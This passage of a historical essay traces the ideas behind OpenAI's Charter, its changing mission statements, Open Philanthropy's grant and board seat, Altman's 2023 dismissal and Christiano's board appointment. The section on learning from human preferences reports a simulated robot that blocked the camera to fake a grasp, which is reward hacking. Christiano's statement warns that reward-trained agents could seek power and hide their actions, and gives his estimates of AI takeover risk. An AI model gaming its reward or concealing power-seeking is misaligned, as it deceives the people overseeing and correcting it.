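Bostrom's book proposes that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity", which closely matches the Charter's mission that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the American law that created NASA in 1958 devoted activities in space to "the benefit of all mankind", and people have promised the same about many other technologies. Effective altruists also try to count everyone's interests equally, but so do others.

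The rest of the clause has a clearer origin inside OpenAI. The founders had spent the autumn of 2017 arguing about who might gain sole control of AGI, and in the Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. Brockman had written in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018 that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity".

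The promise to do "the research required to make AGI safe" has the longest history. Yudkowsky had been calling for such research since 2001, and by 2015 Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the signatories of the Puerto Rico letter were calling for it too. Yudkowsky probably deserves some credit for this clause, if only because he did so much to establish the subject. But the clause leaves out his demand that the research succeed before anyone builds AGI. OpenAI says it will try to build AGI directly, and the Charter sets no point at which OpenAI would stop if the safety research went badly. In the same January email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

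Bostrom's reasoning is easiest to recognise in the promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. He had argued that laboratories in a close race have reason to skimp on safety, and in the Charter OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If the laboratory in second place withdraws, the leader can spend longer on testing without losing its place. Yudkowsky's belief that the first AGI may determine the future leads to the same conclusion, because a laboratory that cares only about the outcome gains nothing by racing carelessly to finish second. The promise is more specific than Bostrom's general advice to collaborate, since it would typically apply once a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

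OpenAI would have to judge both the rival's values and its chances of building AGI first. Sutskever and Brockman had shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was in 2018 the laboratory most likely to build it first. OpenAI could therefore have decided that DeepMind was not "value-aligned" and kept racing it without breaking the Charter's promise. Withdrawing from the race also does less good when several other laboratories are close behind the leader.

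Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show him pressing for this clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy before he joined OpenAI, so this is the best evidence that someone close to effective altruism helped to put a particular idea into the Charter. However, the notes are his own account, and he later left to start a rival company. Brockman expressed a similar idea in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War expression for preferring defeat to nuclear war. Either man could have taken the idea from Bostrom or from the other, or come to it some other way.

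Amodei also made the clause his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew reports that as the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft could veto any merger the clause would require. OpenAI had already softened the language that March, from "we commit to stop competing" in the Charter to "we are willing to merge" in the announcement of its new for-profit company.

The demand for technical leadership is hard to reconcile with this promise. The Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Trying to stay at the front helps create the kind of race that OpenAI promises to leave. The closest precedent for the demand is Shane Legg's argument to Yudkowsky in 2008 that safety research needs a concrete AGI design. The young Yudkowsky might have approved too, since his institute originally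 meant to build AGI itself. But the founders had an obvious reason of their own, since they had already decided at the Menlo Park dinner that the mission required research at the frontier.

The argument for publishing less reached OpenAI from outside. In the Charter, OpenAI says it expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will matter more. Sutskever had accepted the need to publish less in January 2016, in his reply to Alexander's essay. An earlier version of OpenAI's mission page, saved by Open Philanthropy, also says that OpenAI expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

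Even here, Alexander may only have strengthened a view the founders already held, since Altman's June 2015 plan left open how much they would share. The idea of continuing to share safety research while holding back other work is closer to Bostrom's 2016 paper on openness, but nobody at OpenAI discusses that paper in the published emails.

### What a resemblance can prove

Two texts can resemble each other because one writer read the other, because both read a third, or because the same problem suggested the same answer to both. A resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing if it would often occur anyway. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Bostrom influenced a clause. If 80% of laboratories under his influence would promise to benefit all humanity, but so would 60% of other laboratories, finding that promise raises the probability of influence only to 57%. If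 20% of laboratories under his influence would promise to help a rival, but only 1% of others would, finding that promise raises the probability to 95%.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but the arithmetic shows why the unusual promise to assist a competitor is better evidence than the familiar promise to benefit everyone. The comparison is also biased, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote so much about AI that a patient reader could find a precedent in their work for almost any sentence on the subject.

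Bostrom's book also suggests that a company could promise to pay ordinary profits to its shareholders and share anything above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all humanity. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in 2019, when it limited its first investors to 100 times their money and assigned everything beyond that to the non-profit. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, had told him that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. Altman might have started from Bostrom's idea, or he might have reached a similar one because he needed to raise money for a non-profit.

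The published Charter has very few peculiar phrases or doubtful assumptions found only in Yudkowsky's circle. Such features would suggest that it drew on the circle's ideas, much as shared mistakes help scholars trace which manuscripts descend from which. Two scribes can easily copy the same correct word from different sources, but they seldom invent the same error. The Charter does not use the words "superintelligence", "takeoff", "existential", "extinction" or "friendly". The closest it comes to the circle's vocabulary is "value-aligned", which effective altruists used for people who shared their aims, but AI researchers also spoke of aligning a machine's values with people's.

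Drafts showing who made each change would settle much more, as would notes from whoever gave the "external" feedback. Amodei's notes and the emails about Alexander's essay are valuable because they connect a person to an idea at a particular time. For the other clauses, the texts support at most the conclusion that the Charter reflects a good knowledge of the arguments about AI risk and uses the ones compatible with building AGI.

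### The mission on the tax forms

The Charter states OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, in nearly the words the company uses today. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had adopted this mission in 2015. But the launch post stated a different goal, "to advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. A laboratory can advance digital intelligence by doing good research, but to ensure that AGI benefits everyone it must also influence what other laboratories do. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Brockman taking this broader view of the mission: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

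OpenAI's tax returns kept the older wording for much longer. American non-profits must describe their mission on their return each year, and the tax authorities can use the description to check whether they still qualify for their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
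|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about openness and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and said that OpenAI itself would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
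| 2022 | Added that the AI it built would benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with the one-sentence mission |

In 2021, OpenAI's stated mission changed significantly, from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself, although OpenAI had already been trying to do so for years. The mission statement in its tax return for 2018 had dropped the promise of openness. In the Charter, also published in 2018, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research.

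Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, emphasised that the latest version no longer contains "safely". (Willison found five changes, which make six versions.) The loss is real, but the word had been there only since 2022, and the new text is essentially the mission sentence from the Charter, which has a whole clause on safety. OpenAI (2024) also explained the sentence as including "building safe and beneficial AGI". The 2024 tax return also dropped the statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and this cut is harder to dismiss. The phrase dates back to the launch post and had appeared in every earlier version, but it was removed as OpenAI was preparing to give investors a conventional stake in the business.

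OpenAI completed that restructuring in October 2025. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) gives the Foundation's share as 26%, Microsoft's as 27%, and that of employees and other investors as 47%.

The mission sentence gained some legal force in the process. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company and the non-profit have the same mission, and the company needs the non-profit's written approval to change it. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. Because the mission sentence does not mention safety, it matters whether the Charter still applies.

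The memorandum says that the company will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026) reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter, which is the natural reading, though strictly OpenAI promised only to publish it. The Charter was once "so sacred" inside the company that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed it, according to The Next Web's (2020) summary of Karen Hao's reporting.

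In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He kept the mission sentence but did not mention the Charter or repeat its promise to stop and assist. Instead, he wrote that OpenAI expected it would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that these principles guide its work. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the Charter's promise.

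Altman's new principles resemble his email of June 2015 more than they resemble the Charter. He again says that the choice is between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power "in a decentralized way", and that he wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Altman seems to have brought the idea of individual empowerment to OpenAI himself and kept it. The promise closest to Bostrom's thinking first appeared in 2018, when Amodei was at OpenAI to argue for it. The principles Altman published after Amodei left don't include that promise.

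### The verdict in Musk's suit

Musk's lawsuit might have produced an official answer about OpenAI's founding mission. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, that is, of taking money given for one purpose and using it for another. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and he testified that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions.

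On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. The finding means that Musk knew of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he filed in 2024, but it does not establish whether that conduct betrayed OpenAI's mission.

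The emails help explain the finding on timing. In April 2018 Altman showed Musk the Charter, which warned that OpenAI expected to publish less. In March 2019 he sent Musk the announcement of the for-profit company before it came out, and Musk's recorded response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

If the jury had reached the question, it would first have had to choose which text to rely on. Altman's email of June 2015 promised individual empowerment, the launch post promised distribution as wide as safety allowed, and the 2016 tax return promised to share plans openly. Murray and Andhov write that OpenAI's charter committed it to open source, but the 2018 Charter contains no such promise. Musk's lawyer immediately said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should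 have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

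## What effective altruists' money and people did at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, like Musk, was an early donor with a seat on OpenAI's board. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, in three yearly payments of $10 million, and Holden Karnofsky became a director. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Five years earlier he had advised donors against supporting the Singularity Institute, later called MIRI. Each payment to OpenAI was about eight times what MIRI had raised in 2014.

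### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat

Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than the research its money would pay for. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it explained that its case for the grant depended on the partnership, and that Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. It wanted to be close to an organisation that employed top researchers and was openly trying to build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description.

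Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect. Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument from the institute's supporters in 2012, but theirs relied on a tiny chance of success, whereas in 2016 he had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

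Open Philanthropy made the grant expecting the useful safety research to happen inside the laboratories that were building AI, alongside the building, as Shane Legg had held in his old argument with Yudkowsky. Karnofsky planned to argue for more alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research, all of which OpenAI could agree to without slowing down.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely when OpenAI launched, and it listed Scott Alexander's essay on openness among its sources. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since said that it might keep dangerous technologies private. OpenAI changed its public position before it received the grant, so Karnofsky's board seat cannot explain the change.

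Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom OpenAI employed. The choice was sensible, and many people with no connection to OpenAI would have made it. But the ties make it harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy would have offered so much, or trusted OpenAI's leaders so readily, if its staff had not known OpenAI's researchers socially.

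OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who wrote as if they had inside knowledge recalled that Altman was relaxed about it, with an attitude of roughly: "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." On this account, a shortage of money did not lead Altman to sell a board seat.

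The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, had come to a similar view of OpenAI's finances but drew a harsher conclusion. He argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely the approval of a funder known for caring about AI risk. He called the arrangement "mutual validation". The charge is fair, and Open Philanthropy partly admitted its side of it by saying it hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable. But Hoffman could not show that approval was all that either side got.

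By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The three largest of those described earlier, to the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley and MIRI, total about $7.2 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), MIRI received another $3.75 million over three years that October, which is an eighth of what OpenAI received.

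### How much of OpenAI's money it was

As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, by OpenAI's own count. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gives Musk's total as $38 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, its share was:

- of the money from donors other than Musk: 30 ÷ 90, or at most 33%
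- of all donations: 30 ÷ (38 + 90), or at most 23%

Both figures are upper limits, because OpenAI says only that the other donors gave more than $90 million. Open Philanthropy still gave nearly four-fifths as much as Musk and was probably the second-largest donor.

At the time, $10 million a year bought a lot. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in September 2016 Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. But the grant soon stopped mattering, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, about 33 times the whole grant, and another $10 billion in 2023. Because Open Philanthropy had made a gift rather than an investment, it had no shares in the company that OpenAI became and no financial power over it.

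### Karnofsky and the for-profit plan

Within six months of the grant, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. On 22 September 2017, Shivon Zilis reported to Musk what Altman had told her about fundraising. She wrote that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan and had "potentially offered" a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, though he had not firmly committed. Altman had suggested $100 million as a possible figure.

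Zilis was reporting what Altman had told her about Karnofsky, and the figure was Altman's. Altman had a reason to make donations sound plausible. Two days earlier, Musk had said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed themselves to it, and Altman had replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. But he didn't exaggerate wildly. Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

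The larger gift seems never to have arrived. With it and Open Philanthropy's first grant, OpenAI would have raised more than $130 million from donors other than Musk, and it would have had good reason to say so in 2024, in a dispute about how much it owed to Musk. The founders dropped the plan that September because their talks with Musk had collapsed, not because of Karnofsky's displeasure, and they returned to it in 2018.

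When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk still listed Karnofsky among the directors. It also said that, to protect the non-profit's mission, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Karnofsky would have had good reason to ask for rules like these, but the published emails do not show who proposed them. Another $100 million seems unlikely to have kept OpenAI a non-profit for long, because Musk had told the founders in December 2018 that even several hundred million would not be enough and that they needed billions every year.

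Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The commenter on the *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* thread gave only a general answer, partly for legal reasons, saying that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. As the commenter also noted, it is hard to prove what any single director has changed. Still, the partnership was the most expensive early attempt to influence OpenAI, and no publicly known decision is credited to it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

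### The safety team and learning from preferences

The people close to effective altruism who worked at OpenAI had a much more visible effect on it than the director did. Amodei joined in 2016 and led its early safety work. Christiano arrived in 2017 and led alignment research until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that now controls the company. Christiano had also done research with Yudkowsky, but the work the team became known for owed little to MIRI.

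Their problem was how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as doing a graceful backflip. Christiano and Amodei worked on it with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, one of whom was Shane Legg, and published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a machine attempting a task and picks the better one. A second program, called the reward model, learns to give every clip a score that predicts such choices:

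probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose B more often than predicted, training adjusts the scores. Meanwhile, the machine learns by trial and error to earn high scores, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. A simulated robot learned the backflip with less than an hour of a person's time.

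The experiments also showed a weakness in the method. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of error in 2006 with his example of the smiley faces. Christiano thought researchers could learn to deal with it by working on real systems, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a theory first. The method is closer to Bill Hibbard's 2004 proposal, which also relied on people's expressions of agreement.

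OpenAI later used the method on its text-writing programs. By 2022 people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same kind of training made ChatGPT helpful and fairly polite, and ChatGPT made OpenAI rich. So the largest effect that people close to effective altruism had on OpenAI may have come from safety research that was also very good for business. They don't deserve all the credit or blame, since other researchers, such as John Schulman, did much of the work, and somebody would probably have found a way to make chatbots follow instructions anyway. But if Open Philanthropy hoped that safety research inside a leading laboratory would spread through the industry, this research did.

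### The departures to Anthropic

Besides working on safety, Amodei rose to run OpenAI's research and oversaw the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He fought over the Microsoft deal in 2019. Around the end of 2020, he and Daniela left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) count seven former OpenAI leaders among its founders in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, to work on more theoretical problems.

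Some of the movement's money went to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The round was about four times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, though most of the investors were not effective altruists and all of them received shares.

Whether the departures were a success or a failure for effective altruism depends on one's view of Anthropic, but they clearly reduced the movement's influence at OpenAI. The people best placed to argue for caution had decided that they could do more elsewhere, and OpenAI's leaders no longer had to win them over. The field also gained another well-funded competitor. The complaint that founding OpenAI made DeepMind harder to slow down applies equally to Anthropic's effect on OpenAI. By May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

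### Altman's dismissal as a test

Two people with ties to effective altruism still had power at OpenAI after 2021 because they sat on its board. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a Georgetown University policy institute that it funded. When she became a director in September 2021, OpenAI (2021) quoted Brockman praising her thinking about "the long-term risks and effects of AI". Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, was a trustee of one of the movement's main charities.

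On 17 November 2023 they voted with Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, to dismiss Altman. The board announced, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman returned to OpenAI five days later.

At a dinner that month, shortly before the dismissal, Peter Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in the dangers of AI, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. After the dismissal, much of the press took up the same idea. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that effective altruism had fuelled the blow-up, and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first investors, blamed the directors' devotion to it. On this account, the dismissal was a coup by effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down. The word "coup"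 may have come from inside the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

The directors gave their own reasons under oath in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, and spoke mostly about honesty. Toner said in recorded testimony that there was "no single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. McCauley spoke of lies, repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

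Neither of them started the discussions, which according to Toner began when Sutskever came to her with his own worries. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and he compiled a 52-page document at the board's request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that he confirmed he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

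Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in defending a decision that lost them their seats. Sutskever is a better witness, since he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI and had a financial reason to speak well of the man running it. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was not on the board, and she made much the same complaint. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

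The vote also doesn't fit well with the story of a coup by effective altruists. OpenAI had six directors, so dismissing Altman took four votes. Two came from Toner and McCauley. The others came from Sutskever, a co-founder who had spent his career making neural networks more powerful, and D'Angelo, a businessman with no known ties to the movement. The dismissal would have failed without Toner and McCauley, unless other directors in their seats had read Sutskever's 52 pages and voted the same way.

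But candour and safety were closely linked here. In her most serious example, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. McCauley worried about weak oversight because she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. A director who thinks a company may build something catastrophic will care a great deal about its chief executive's honesty, and may act on evidence that another director would overlook. Altman had also complained to Toner that autumn about a paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

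The best evidence for the coup theory is that, after dismissing Altman, the directors met Anthropic's leaders to discuss a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in court and said he was "not excited" about it. The merger would have put Amodei and other former OpenAI employees with ties to effective altruism in charge of OpenAI. But the directors suddenly needed someone who could run a large AI laboratory, and few people could. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they dismissed Altman in order to bring Anthropic in.

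Ideology therefore partly explains why two of the directors took Altman's conduct so seriously, but not why Sutskever spent a year collecting evidence or why Murati complained.

### What the staff did

Thiel's warning that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's employees can also be checked against what they did soon afterward, when almost all of them had to take sides. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to take them, unless the board resigned. If Yudkowsky had programmed half of them, and they had acted on it, at most about 385 could have signed.

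The letter is weaker evidence of what the signers believed. Many of them owned shares they would soon be able to sell at a high price, and refusing to sign is hard when most of the office has signed. Sutskever, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, signed too, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Thiel may have been right that many of OpenAI's staff shared some of Yudkowsky's fears, but he was wrong to think this would make them loyal to anyone else who shared them.

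The plan that began with Karnofsky's seat had a weakness. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and they owed nothing to investors. McCauley told the court that when she joined, she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investors' pressure. But the company depended mainly on staff who could leave and computers that Microsoft owned. Once the staff threatened to go, the directors could keep their decision only by losing the laboratory they were supposed to oversee. They had also explained themselves so poorly that hardly anyone outside the board knew what Altman was supposed to have done. A better explanation might have kept more of the staff, though it could not have made people ignore that much money.

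Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. Campbell had seen the company turn from research to products over several years, so the failed attempt to remove Altman may only have sped up a change already under way.

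### Christiano's return

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He still held the Foundation post in mid-November (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He has more history with Yudkowsky's circle than Karnofsky, Toner or McCauley had, but no funder's money came with his appointment. OpenAI chose him, and the OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

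He began to do so the same day. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He worries partly about training by reward, the field in which he made his name. Companies now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thinks this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

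In the LessWrong discussion *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter who shares Christiano's fears and had also been affiliated with OpenAI criticized his decision to join. The commenter wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave in "low-integrity ways", and expected Christiano to stop speaking honestly about the AI companies.

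So far he has kept speaking publicly. Constantin reports that in a podcast interview published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also wanted developers to pause their work on better training algorithms until the results were harder to steal, and said that fixing the security would take at least months. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and admitted that few people agree with him. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with him.

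## Would OpenAI have been founded without the AI safety movement

Christiano's critics and defenders disagree about whether someone who fears AI should help run an AI company. A larger version of this dispute concerns the whole AI safety movement: Yudkowsky's institute, the rationalists, Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues, and the effective altruists who took up AI risk. People tend to conflate the questions of whether the movement helped cause OpenAI's founding, whether OpenAI would have existed without it, and whether its members are to blame for what followed.

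The answers can differ. Suppose two campers each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Both campers helped cause the fire, yet the forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match. How much blame each deserves depends on other things, such as whether they knew how dry the forest was.

The AI safety movement was clearly one of OpenAI's causes. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces the company from Yudkowsky through Thiel and DeepMind to Altman, and most of those links are real. But "launched" suggests that the revolution would not have begun otherwise. A record of who met whom cannot establish that, because we would also have to guess what the same people would have done if they had never met.

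### What would have happened otherwise

The answer depends largely on what counts as OpenAI. The non-profit that Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever announced in December 2015 depended on many accidents, including a text message on the day of the launch, and almost any change to the preceding years might have prevented it. The emergence of some rich American laboratory trying to build AGI before Google depended much less on chance, and most people who argue about OpenAI's effect on the world care about that broader possibility.

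Hassabis and Legg were already looking for money to build AGI when they met Thiel in 2010. Without Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit, they would probably have started DeepMind anyway, but they might have taken another year or two to find a backer, or stayed small. Jaan Tallinn, who became an early investor, was one possible substitute. He has described approaching Hassabis because he thought AI companies should hear the argument about safety. Tallinn knew that argument through Yudkowsky's circle, however, so he could have replaced Yudkowsky's introduction but not the whole movement.

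Google would have been far ahead in AI by 2015 even without DeepMind. It had hired the creators of AlexNet, including Sutskever, in 2013. But most of Google's own researchers were improving its products, while DeepMind spoke openly of AGI. Musk might have worried less about a Google focused on improving search and translation.

Altman was excited about AGI in February 2014, before he showed any sign of fearing it. Without Bostrom's book and the people who read its drafts, Altman might still have started an AI laboratory through Y Combinator, though it would more likely have been an ordinary company. The researchers depended on the movement least, since most of them wanted to work on neural networks with other good people.

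Musk's money was probably the part of OpenAI's founding that depended most on the AI safety movement. He gave it because he was afraid of AI, and it is hard to think of another reason for him to give $38 million to a non-profit that competed with a friend's company. The people best known for alarming him, Hassabis and Bostrom, both had ties to Yudkowsky. Altman and Brockman might have gone ahead with less money, but Musk also helped to attract Sutskever, and the laboratory would have been much weaker without Sutskever.

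Without the AI safety movement, somebody would probably still have started a large laboratory to compete with Google within a few years. It would have started later than OpenAI did, and it would probably not have been a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity.

### How the guesses combine

Numbers can show how such guesses fit together. The ones below are only illustrative, since nobody can measure them. Take the route that runs through DeepMind:

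- a 0.5 chance that DeepMind would not have found its money in time without Yudkowsky
- a 0.5 chance that, without a thriving DeepMind, Google would not have frightened Musk
- a 0.7 chance that, without a frightened Musk, nobody would have founded OpenAI

OpenAI depended on Yudkowsky by this route only if all three are true:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175

That is a little more than one chance in six, although each link alone looks at least 50% likely. An account can be accurate at every step even if the outcome would probably have happened anyway.

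Multiplying the numbers assumes that the links are independent, which they probably aren't. If investors were as keen on AI by 2014 as they seem to have been, their enthusiasm could have made up for the loss of Yudkowsky at several points. If hardly anyone respectable would have been involved with AGI, several links would have failed together. The more the links tend to hold or fail together, the more likely it is that the whole chain depended on Yudkowsky, and with these numbers the chance could be as high as 0.5. If a link tends to hold just when another fails, the chance could be as low as zero.

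The sum also leaves out other routes. Bostrom's book and the readers of Altman's drafts influenced Altman without going through DeepMind. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that he would never have proposed a laboratory without them. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one was indispensable is:

1 − (1 − 0.175) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.34

This higher figure, 0.34, is for the movement as a whole, not for Yudkowsky alone. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that another billionaire, from outside the movement and impressed by neural networks, would have paid for a similar laboratory at about the same time. If the earlier guesses left out this possibility, the figure falls to 0.17.

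Someone who thinks that Musk was irreplaceable, and that only the movement could have frightened him about AI, would arrive at a probability well above one half. The arithmetic shows that most of the disagreement is about Musk and his possible substitutes, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### The charge that warnings sped up the race

If the movement did help to start OpenAI, it may have hastened the danger it warned about. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised this possibility in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said his friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been "to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI" and speed up AI in general.

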